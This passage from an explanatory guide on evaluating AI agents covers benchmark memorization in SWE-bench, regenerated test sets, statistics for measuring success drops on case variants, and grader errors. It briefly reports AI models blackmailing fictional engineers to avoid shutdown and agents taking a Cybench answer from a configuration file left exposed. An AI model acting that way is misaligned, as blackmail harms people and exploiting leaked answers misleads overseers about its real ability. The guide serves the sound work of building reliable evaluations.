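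The refund team can match fresh cases to old ones in the same way. For each old case, it can look for a new request that depends on the same policy rule, involves the same number of orders and takes about as many tool calls to resolve. It can then have staff solve both sets without seeing the answers. If they make about as many mistakes on each, the sets are probably about equally hard.

### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

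Another way to look for memorization is to withhold the information a task requires. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a bug report and the name of the project, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name one file that needed changing. The researchers compared SWE-bench Verified with other SWE-bench tasks, newer bug reports from the same projects, and reports from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

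| Source of the bug reports | Reports | o3 | Average of ten models | Average when the report contains no file path or import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer reports, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The averages are calculated from the rounded values in the study's chart, which shows accuracies of up to 56% for the seven other projects. The study's text gives a maximum of 53%.

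A model can often infer which file is faulty without having seen the fix. About 27% of the reports in SWE-bench Verified contain the file's path, and others contain strong hints. For example, a scikit-learn report about a class called `RidgeClassifierCV` includes the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, so a programmer who knows the library would look for a file about ridge regression in the `linear_model` folder. The 50% accuracy on newer reports roughly shows how accurate a model can be using hints and general knowledge, which leaves about 17 points on SWE-bench Verified to attribute to memory.

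Clearer reports probably explain little of the 17 points. People had selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for clarity, but accuracy on the rest of SWE-bench was only about three points lower. Changes in a project's layout over time could also explain some of the difference, since a model may have learned where older code is without having seen the particular bug.

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized individual tasks and also favor the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Their figures support the first claim much better than the second. If the models had an advantage on those projects, they should do better on newer reports from them than on reports from other popular projects, but the averages are almost identical. The models did worse on a set of C# tasks and a set of code-restructuring tasks, but the first set is in another programming language and the second has descriptions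 of only about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words).

In a second experiment, the models saw the file with the relevant functions removed and had to write those functions. In Claude Opus 4's code for SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the official fix, compared with 18.2% for newer reports from the same projects. In a third experiment, the models saw only the code before each passage the fix had changed. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. That figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not repeat this test on new tasks, and a changed passage can be a single line that many programmers would write the same way.

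In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to name every file that a fix would change. Their comparison sets were 500 BeetleBox reports from five projects, including Ansible and LangChain, and two groups of reports from 2025, after the models' training data ended. They ran each test once with the report alone and once with a list of the project's files added. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those for 3.7 were similar.

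| Source of the bug reports | All files found, report only | At least one found, report only | All files found, with file list | At least one found, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

The model gave a complete answer from the report alone over five times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. Prathifkumar and colleagues consider this difference hard to explain without memorization. But much of it may come from the number of files in each fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the model found every file in 89% of the tasks where it found at least one, compared with 28% on BeetleBox. BeetleBox fixes therefore probably involve more files, which makes a complete answer harder.

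Counting an answer as correct if it names at least one correct file reduces that problem, and by this measure the model was 1.7 times as accurate on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. When given a list of files, it did slightly better on the January 2025 reports than on SWE-bench Verified, so file names alone reveal a lot. The remaining gap of 30 to 39 points without the list could come from memorized tasks or from better knowledge of how SWE-bench's projects are organized. Liang and colleagues separate these causes better by comparing old and new reports from the same projects.

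Neither study measures how much memorization adds to an agent's success rate. A coding agent with access to the project can search for the right file, so remembering it may save only a few steps.

### Coding sets that are renewed

Some coding benchmarks regularly add new tasks to test models on problems they are unlikely to have seen. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes one, SWE-bench-Live, in which an agent sets up the software for each new task and automated test runs check the bug report against its fix. Models solved fewer of its tasks than of those in fixed benchmarks. They had particular trouble with large projects and with fixes that changed several files, so some of the difference may come from harder tasks.

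*SWE-rebench* (2025) also collects tasks automatically, and its team runs every model themselves with the same simple scaffold and prompts. One reason, according to its website, is that developers often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench. Using a shared scaffold avoids rewarding that tuning.

The leaderboard published by SWE-rebench (2026) has results for 57 tasks from February 2026:

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once in five runs |
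|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 64.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.3% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points. That can't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is about six points with only 57 tasks. The site also flags a score as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks is older than the model's release. This rule is cautious, because developers usually finish collecting most training data months before releasing a model.

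Scores on the fixed set are much higher. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, so it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. If about 82 of the tasks are faulty, as OpenAI's audit suggests, Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of those, which is hard to explain by ability alone.

The gap between 97% and 65% still doesn't measure memorization, because the two scores come from different models on different tasks. Even the monthly scores on SWE-rebench are not comparable with each other, since new rules and a new mix of tasks can move a score by 20 points without any change in the model. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on the February ones. Between those two rounds, the benchmark's makers removed an 80-step limit, stopped giving the models a worked example, and began to supply, for some tasks, the names of functions that the tests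 call.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using one model and one scaffold for old and new tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the old tasks with all four changes narrowed the gap by 11.2 points. The remaining 18.3 points could come from the newer tasks being harder or from the model still remembering the old tasks despite the disguise, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

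A fairer comparison would pair each new task with an old one from the same project that has a bug report of similar length and a fix of similar size, and would run both with the same scaffold and limits. Pairing shrinks the sample but removes several of the differences that affect the studies above. The tester can also run an agent whose model predates both sets of tasks, to see whether one set is harder.

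### Fresh scenarios from a description of a behavior

Safety tests have the same weakness as coding benchmarks. If papers and news reports have described a scenario in which an AI system is about to be shut down, a model's training data may include both the scenario and people's opinions about the right response. The model's good behavior in the test may then depend on recognizing the scenario.

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, generates test scenarios from a description of a behavior instead of using a fixed set. A language model first works out what the behavior is and why it matters. It then invents situations that might elicit the behavior, including the user and the tools in each. Bloom runs the tested model in these situations, with another model playing the user and simulating the tools' replies. Finally, a judge model rates how strongly the behavior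 appears in each conversation. Each run can produce new scenarios, so a developer can't prepare a model for them one by one. The tester has to publish the configuration used to generate the scenarios so that others can reproduce the results.

To validate Bloom, Anthropic staff rated 40 conversations by hand and compared their ratings with those of 11 possible judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the staff, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The staff also used Bloom to compare ordinary Claude models with versions that had each been given one of ten unusual behaviors. Bloom distinguished the altered version from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, and a manual review showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

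These checks show that Bloom can detect pronounced behaviors and that its judge's verdicts largely match people's, but they do not establish that two sets of generated scenarios are equally difficult. A change in a model's score from one set to the next may therefore come from the scenarios rather than the model. The model that generates the scenarios was probably also trained on published safety tests and may produce close copies of them. A tester can search for such copies before the run, and can give an older and a newer model the same new scenarios instead of comparing scores from different sets.

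A refund team could use the same method with a description such as "issues a refund without checking the delivery date". The generator would invent customers who are in a hurry, claim a colleague has already approved the refund, or mention an earlier exception. The team would still have to check each scenario against the policy, because a generated customer might be entitled to the refund.

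## Measuring the drop from original cases to variants

The tester runs the agent on the base cases and the variants, then calculates how far its success rate falls. Because an agent's results vary a good deal between runs and between cases, a careless comparison can show a drop of several percentage points where there is none, or miss a real one.

### The procedure

1. Freeze everything except the cases: the model version, the scaffold, the settings, the simulated customer, and the grader with its prompt.
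2. Rerun the base cases in the same period as the variants, mixing the two, and start every run from a fresh copy of the database.
3. Run each base case several times.
4. For each case, subtract its success rate on the variants from its success rate on the original, then average these differences.
5. Report the drop for each kind of variant as well as the overall figure.

Mixing the base and variant runs keeps changes that the tester can't see from skewing the comparison. If she runs the base cases on Monday and the variants on Thursday, lower scores caused by an overloaded server on Thursday will look like an effect of the variants. Starting each run with a fresh database keeps anything left over from the last one, such as an old refund note, from helping or hindering the agent.

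The tester also needs a rule for runs that crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark of business workflows with 507 tasks and 20 runs of each, counts connection errors and other system errors as failures, according to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). The tester could instead repeat such runs. Either rule is acceptable if she chooses it before seeing the results and applies it to both base cases and variants. Neither rule applies to faults she injected, because the agent's response to them is part of the test.

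Comparing the base cases with themselves is a simple check on the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The refund team could treat half of its base runs as variants. An apparent drop well outside the margin of error would suggest a mistake in the software or the statistics.

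### Why a published score is a poor baseline

Taking the base success rate from a leaderboard and running only the variants saves money but can misstate the drop. The published score comes from a different setup, and the setup can affect scores more than the variants do. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarizes an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI, which found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also depend on which company serves the model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, partly because of cut-off replies and wrongly transmitted settings.

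Suppose the refund agent has a published score of 88%, but succeeds on 82% of base runs and 66% of variant runs in the tester's own setup. The drop from the published score to the variant runs is 22 points, but six of those points were already lost on the base runs, so they have nothing to do with the variants. A published score may also be the best result from many versions of the agent, which inflates it through the selection effect described earlier.

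### How much results vary between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores among the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

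The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. In practice, servers still batch and round their calculations slightly differently, and across the experiment, lowering the temperature did not reliably reduce the variation between runs. It also changed how well the agent performed. With one scaffold, the success rate of the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce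 noise. The tester should use the temperature that the agent will use in deployment.

Newer agents' scores also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times each. Hy4-Preview, the best of them, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% overall. Across the eight agents, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points.

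Scores on single cases are much less stable than averages. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. If the first score had come from an original case and the second from a variant, a tester could have mistaken this run-to-run variation for an effect of the variant.

### An example with 50 cases

Suppose the refund team has 50 base cases and makes four variants of each: a reworded request, a missing fact, a delivery date at the edge of the limit, and a tool that times out. The team runs each original four times and each variant once. The agent succeeds in 164 of the 200 original runs (82%) and 132 of the 200 variant runs (66%). It passes all four original runs in 31 of the 50 cases, and all four variants in 19.

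Let A₀ be the success rate on the originals and A₁ the success rate on the variants.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A₀ − A₁ | 16 percentage points |
| Relative drop | (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ | 19.5% |
| Success ratio, capped at 1 | min(A₁ / A₀, 1) | 0.80 |
| Success on every variant | Share of cases in which all four variants pass | 38% |
| pass^4 on the originals | Share of cases in which all four original runs pass | 62% |

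The absolute drop shows how many more requests will fail, here 16 in every hundred, and the relative drop shows what fraction of its original success rate the agent lost. Reporting A₀ and A₁ lets the reader calculate either.

Rabanser and colleagues used the capped ratio, which hides gains. If a team averages capped ratios over several kinds of variant, only the losses count, so the average can make an agent look brittle even when its overall success rate stayed the same. Using the uncapped difference avoids this.

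Requiring success on every variant is a much stricter measure. *WinoPron* (2024), a test of how language systems interpret pronouns, gives each group of closely related sentences the score of its worst member, so the whole group fails if one sentence does. The result depends heavily on group size. An agent that passes each variant independently 95% of the time passes all of five variants 77% of the time and all of twenty only 36% of the time. Scores of this kind are comparable only if the groups contain the same number of variants.

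### Success in repeated runs of one case

The measure pass^k looks similar, but it covers repeated runs of each unchanged case. Yao and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* as the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

The two measures can differ widely for the same agent. An agent that always refunds the $80 order as originally worded, but always fails when the customer writes informally, has a perfect pass^k on the original and never passes every variant. In the 50-case example, the most informative comparison is between the 62% on the originals and the 38% on the variants. Both figures require four successes, and luck in individual runs lowers both, so they should be about equal if the variants made no difference. Reporting only the 38% would make all the failures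 look like an effect of the variants, including those that would have occurred on the originals.

In *τ-bench* itself, pass^k also reflects some rewording, because the simulated customer's wording varies between runs.

If c of n runs of a case succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that case is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose three of four runs succeeded and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs of runs, three contain only successes, so the estimate is 50%. Simply squaring the success rate gives 0.75², or 56%, which is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut in effect counts the same run twice, which is not the same as making a new one. With 10 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, the shortcut gives 3.1% and the correct estimate is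 1.6%.

A different measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several fixes and keep one that works, but not a shop, which can't issue several refunds and keep only the correct one. The two measures' names are easy to confuse. For example, Khanal and colleagues report GPT-4o's 25% as pass@8.

### The margin of error

To find the margin of error, the tester first calculates one difference for each case. If the agent passes the $80 blender case in all four original runs and in two of its four variants, the difference is 50 points. Suppose the 50 differences have a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of their average is

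35 / √50 = 4.95 points,

and the 95% interval is 16 ± 1.96 × 4.95, or 6.3 to 25.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with a modest drop or a severe one, but hardly with none.

A common mistake is to treat all 400 runs as independent. The standard error is then

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) = 0.043,

or 4.3 points. This is too small because the 400 runs come from only 50 cases, and runs of the same case tend to end the same way. Miller calls such groups clusters and gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly the results within each cluster move together. His real example closest to a set of variants is MGSM, in which 250 mathematics problems each appear in ten languages. The standard error is 0.86 points if the 2,500 questions count as independent and 1.62 points with clustering. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages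 of text, clustering tripled it, from 0.44 to 1.34.

In the refund example the mistake is smaller because a second effect works in the other direction. A difficult case is likely to be difficult in both its original and its altered form, so part of the variation between cases cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. Suppose the case averages have a standard deviation of 30 points for the originals and 38 for the variants. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared the two averages as if they came from different cases, the standard error would be

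√(30² + 38²) / √50 = 6.8 points.

Pairing lowers it to 4.95, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between a case's two averages. Miller recommends the paired analysis whenever two results come from the same questions, since it requires no extra data. When every case has the same number of runs, averaging the 50 differences accounts for both clustering and pairing.

With only 50 cases, the interval is approximate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formulas are inadequate for tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. For example, if an agent passes all ten cases of one kind, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an agent that fails 20% of the time would have an 11% chance of passing all ten. For the refund example, a small-sample correction (the t-distribution) widens the interval only slightly,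 to between 6.1 and 25.9.

The tester can also use a bootstrap, which estimates the margin of error by resampling the data. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a version suited to agents. For the refund test, a program would draw 50 cases at random from the 50, with repeats allowed, and keep all the runs of each case it drew. It would then recalculate the drop. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual runs instead of whole cases would repeat the mistake of treating runs of the same case as independent.

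### What an average hides

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose the tester makes five variants of each case, and both agents succeed in 66% of variant runs. The first agent has a 66% chance of passing a variant of any case. The second always passes the variants of half the cases and has a 32% chance of passing a variant of the others.

| Measure | Same chance on every case | Half certain, half at 32% |
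|---|---|---|
| Average success | 66% | 66% |
| All five variants pass | 12.5% | 50% |
| At least one of five passes | 99.5% | 93% |

The first figure in the second row is 0.66⁵, and the second figure is the average of 1 and 0.32⁵. If the team can recognize which requests the second agent handles well and send the others to a person, that agent is more useful to the shop, because the first agent has no group of requests that it handles reliably.

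Real agents tend to resemble the second. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run with one scaffold. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.5% of them five times in a row, but its pass^5 was 15.5%. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, but the configuration passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

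Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of stability with outcome consistency, the average over cases of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a case that succeed. It equals 1 for a case that always passes or always fails and 0 for one that passes half the time. If the tester knew the true rates, the first agent in the table would score 0.10 and the second 0.56. With only a few runs per case, the measure comes out too high. With five runs, a case with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.20 on average instead of 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

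An average drop can also combine losses on some cases with gains on others. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's results on 104 banking tasks from *Thinkingbox* before and after further training. Average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but it fell on 28 of the tasks. The refund team should likewise list the cases with the largest differences and read their records, since a 16-point average drop might come from a few cases where success falls to zero.

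### Adding cases, variants or runs

The tester can narrow the interval by adding cases, variants or runs, but each addition answers a different question.

| What the tester wants to know | What to add |
|---|---|
| Does the drop hold for other refund requests? | Base cases, each with its own variants |
| Does it hold for other changes of the same kind to these cases? | Variants of the existing cases |
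| Does the agent reliably fail this particular variant? | Runs of that variant |

Only new cases reduce all the sources of uncertainty. The 35-point standard deviation gives a variance of 1,225. Suppose 450 of this comes from luck in individual runs and 775 from real differences between cases in the size of the drop. Doubling the runs of every original and variant halves the part due to luck and lowers the standard error from 4.95 to 4.5 points. Using the same 400 extra runs on 50 new cases lowers it to 3.5. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error for the original 50 cases would be 3.9 points.

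Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks can make a success rate look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, and this figure kept shrinking as they added runs of the same 20 tasks.

More runs are enough if the tester cares only about the cases she already has. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. They assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Every run uses the same 500 tasks, so the calculation doesn't include uncertainty about how the agents would do on other tasks.

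Repeated runs are still worthwhile up to a point. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Wang compared many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, luck in individual answers usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models needed to differ by 11 points for statistical significance. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone reduced this to eight points, and doing both reduced it to between two and four. Comparisons between a base case and its variants should benefit in the same way, because the same agent attempts both. By Miller's calculations, if the cases' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, going from one run to four halves the variance of an average score, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it.

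Running four variants once each usually gives a better estimate of the average drop than running one variant four times, because it also averages out the peculiarities of individual variants. But a single run is weak evidence about any one variant, since an agent with a 66% success rate still fails about a third of the time. If the agent fails all ten runs of the same variant, its true success rate on that variant is very probably below 26%.

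The tester can calculate beforehand the smallest drop her test can detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 14 points with 50 cases, or 22 points with 20 cases and the same standard deviation. She would need about 385 cases to detect a five-point drop. A small test that finds no significant drop is therefore weak evidence that the agent is robust.

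### Testing many kinds of variant

Reporting results separately for each kind of variant increases the chance of a false alarm, because each comparison can produce one. If a tester checks 12 independent kinds of variant that have no effect, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, she has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" change.

The 50-case example has four kinds of variant. Suppose the per-case differences for each kind have a standard deviation of 45 points, larger than before because each variant had only one run. The standard error for each kind is then 6.4 points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variants had no effect.

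| Kind of variant | Success | Drop in points | p-value | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool times out | 54% | 28 | 0.00001 | 0.0125 |
| Missing fact | 64% | 18 | 0.005 | 0.0167 |
| Date at the edge of the limit | 68% | 14 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Reworded request | 78% | 4 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

Holm's method keeps the risk of any false alarm at 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 4, the second with 0.05 / 3, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. The drops for tool faults and missing facts are significant. The 14-point drop for dates would have been significant if tested alone, but here its p-value is slightly above the limit. The team should report it as a likely problem that needs testing on more cases, rather than conclude that there is no problem.

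The Benjamini–Hochberg method works better when there are dozens of kinds and the aim is to decide what to investigate next. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5%, and the date result would pass under it as well. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes corrections for multiple tests and paired and clustered calculations.

The same caution applies to lists of individual cases. Milletarì and Kundu counted the *Thinkingbox* tasks on which further training had significantly changed the success rate, but they did not correct for the number of tasks. They found 46 among the 104 banking tasks, far more than chance would produce. They found only ten among the 98 retail tasks, and chance could account for up to about five of those.

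The tester can avoid much of this by naming one main comparison before the run, usually the overall drop, and treating the others as exploratory. She should also report every kind she tested, because a reader can't correct for comparisons she leaves out.

### Errors by the grader

All these calculations take the grader's verdicts as correct. Let T be the share of successful runs that the grader passes, F the share of failed runs that it wrongly passes, and s the agent's true success rate. The measured success rate is

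T × s + F × (1 − s).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two error rates into its estimates. If the rates are the same for base cases and variants, the measured drop is (T − F) times the true drop. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.10, a true drop of 16 points is measured as 13.6, so the agent looks somewhat more robust than it is.

A grader that treats variants differently can produce an apparent drop, as with the informal replies described earlier. Suppose the agent succeeds 82% of the time on both the base cases and informal variants, but the grader passes 95% of its successful runs on the base cases and only 85% on the variants. Measured success then falls by 8.2 points, from 79.7% to 71.5%. Adding cases or runs would make the tester more confident in this drop without correcting the grading error.

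Language-model graders add further uncertainty, because a different model or prompt might have given different verdicts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored this uncertainty were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one grader's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, although the effect differed with another pair of models.

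Comparing base cases with variants cancels part of this uncertainty. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, to some graders being consistently stricter than others. If the same strict grader lowers both averages equally, the difference between them stays the same. This is the reason to freeze the grader along with the agent, but freezing doesn't help when the grader's strictness depends on the wording.

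To check, the tester can draw a random sample of runs from the base cases and another from the variants, and have a person grade them without seeing the grader's verdicts. This gives an estimate of T and F for each group, and the true success rate is then

s = (measured success − F) / (T − F).

For the informal variants above, the corrected figure is (0.715 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 82%, so the apparent drop disappears. The error rates are also estimates, so the corrected figure has a wider margin of error than the raw one, especially when the sample is small.

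## Deciding what a drop means and what to do about it

In the example with 50 cases, the refund agent succeeded on 82% of original runs and 66% of variant runs. The 16-point drop could come from chance, invalid variants, harder variants, general brittleness or overfitting, and each calls for a different response. If the drop came from 30 variants with the wrong expected outcome, a team that retrains its agent to fix it will waste its effort and may make the agent worse. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that diagnosis is harder for agents because a change in performance can come from any of several components.

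### Five explanations to check in order

The order of the checks matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, comparing the agent with a second one is misleading if a tenth of the variants are invalid.

| Explanation | Check | Results that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate the interval for the drop and repeat some of the runs | The interval includes zero, or different cases fail the second time |
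| Invalid variants or grading errors | Have someone who hasn't seen the results work out the correct outcomes, and read passed and failed runs | Many "failed" runs were correct, and the drop shrinks without the invalid variants |
| Harder variants | Have staff and several other agents attempt the originals and the variants | Nearly everyone does worse on the variants |
| General brittleness | Make the same changes to fresh cases | Staff find the variants as easy as the originals, but the agent drops on old and fresh cases alike |
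| Overfitting | Compare old cases with equally hard fresh ones, and search the scaffold and logs for details of the old cases | The agent does better on the old originals, or gives old answers to changed cases |

Several explanations can be true at once, so the team should estimate how much of the drop each one accounts for.

The team has already accounted for chance in the overall drop by computing an interval, which ran from 6.3 to 25.7 points. That interval applies to refund requests in general, not only to these 50 cases. Statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. But single cases vary much more between runs than the average does, so a case that passed last week and fails today may have failed by chance.

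Reading the transcripts of the runs often reveals an invalid test faster than statistics can. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, describes an evaluation by Buleandra, an Anthropic employee, in which a newer model seemed to have improved substantially. The transcripts showed that the model had begun adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation software, and much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect. A similar defect could lower scores on the variants in the refund test if, for example, only the variants had order histories long enough to trigger it.

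Grading errors can also distort measures other than the success rate. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents' predictions of their own success looked better in almost every case after researchers removed the *τ-bench* tasks with known grading errors. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

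Some variants are harder than the originals for anyone. If a request lacks an order number, an agent has to notice that it's missing and ask for it, then do everything the original required. If staff resolve 98% of the originals but only 88% of these variants, the team shouldn't expect the agent to match its original score. But people and agents find different things difficult, so the team should also see how other agents do on both sets.

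### When success does not drop

A small drop can mean that the agent is robust or that the variants are too close to the originals. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test of models that control robots, changed seven aspects of each task, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Further experiments suggested that this drop was relatively small because the models relied less on the instruction than expected and may have inferred the task from what the camera showed.

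A refund agent could look robust for the same reason if it ignores the customer's message, looks up her latest order and refunds it if the policy allows. No paraphrase of her message will make it fail. The tester can expose it by changing what she wants, for instance to an exchange or just to know how many days she has left to return the item.

Testers can check the variants by running them on a program that is certain to have overfitted, such as one that looks up the order number in a table and performs the outcome recorded for that order. If this program passes, the variants can't detect memorization, however many there are.

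An agent may also show no drop because its developer has already tuned it on similar variants, or because it fails most of the original cases and its score can't fall much further.

### Comparison with an agent that has not met the cases

To separate overfitting from the other causes, the team can run the same originals and variants on an agent that has never met them. Suppose this comparison agent succeeds on 74% of the original runs and 68% of the variant runs. It can't have memorized the cases, so its six-point drop estimates the combined effect of harder variants and ordinary brittleness. The extra drop of the agent under test is

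(82 − 66) − (74 − 68) = 10 points.

This figure is less certain than either drop alone because it contains the errors of both. The per-case differences had a standard deviation of 35 points for the agent under test. If it is 30 points for the comparison agent and the errors are independent, the standard error is

√(35² + 30²) / √50 = 6.5 points,

and the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 22.8. The agent under test clearly does worse on the variants, but 50 cases are too few to show that overfitting is responsible for any of it. With the same figures, about 82 cases would make the interval just exclude zero. A test of that size would still miss a true extra drop of ten points half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 167 cases.

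The errors are probably not independent, since both agents attempt the same variants and an unusually hard one is likely to lower both scores. The team should therefore subtract one agent's drop from the other's for each case and calculate the standard error from the standard deviation of the 50 differences. If the two agents' drops have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.6 points and the interval becomes 0.9 to 19.1.

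The agents' starting points can matter too, because an agent that succeeds more often can lose more points. The comparison agent lost 8.1% of its original success. The same relative loss would be 6.6 points for the agent under test, leaving an extra drop of 9.4 points, so it makes little difference here whether the drops are compared in points or as shares of original success. It would make a large difference if the comparison agent had started at 30%.

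Attributing the ten points to overfitting also assumes that the two agents are equally brittle. The best comparison agent is therefore as similar as possible to the one under test. If the team suspects that it tuned its scaffold too closely to the test cases, it can run the same model with an earlier version of the scaffold from before the tuning. If it suspects that the model memorized the cases, it needs a different model for the comparison, and an older model may be more brittle for unrelated reasons.

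It is also hard to be sure that a model hasn't been exposed to a published test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which AI models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and consider both certain to be unaware of the published scenario because both models' initial training ended before it was published. But they name Haiku 4.5 as one of two released models whose later training included similar scenarios. Knowing when a model's initial training ended is therefore not enough to establish that it is unexposed.

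Even a model trained before the test existed can find answers while it works. CAISI, NIST's center for AI standards, discovered that agents working on a task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had found the solution in a configuration file that evaluators had left accessible by mistake. The comparison agent therefore needs the same restrictions on files and internet access as the agent under test.

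### What fresh cases offer instead

Fresh cases avoid the search for an unexposed agent, because the agent under test hasn't met them either. The team writes or collects new refund requests of matched difficulty and makes the same kinds of variants from them. It then has four success rates for one agent, as in these invented examples:

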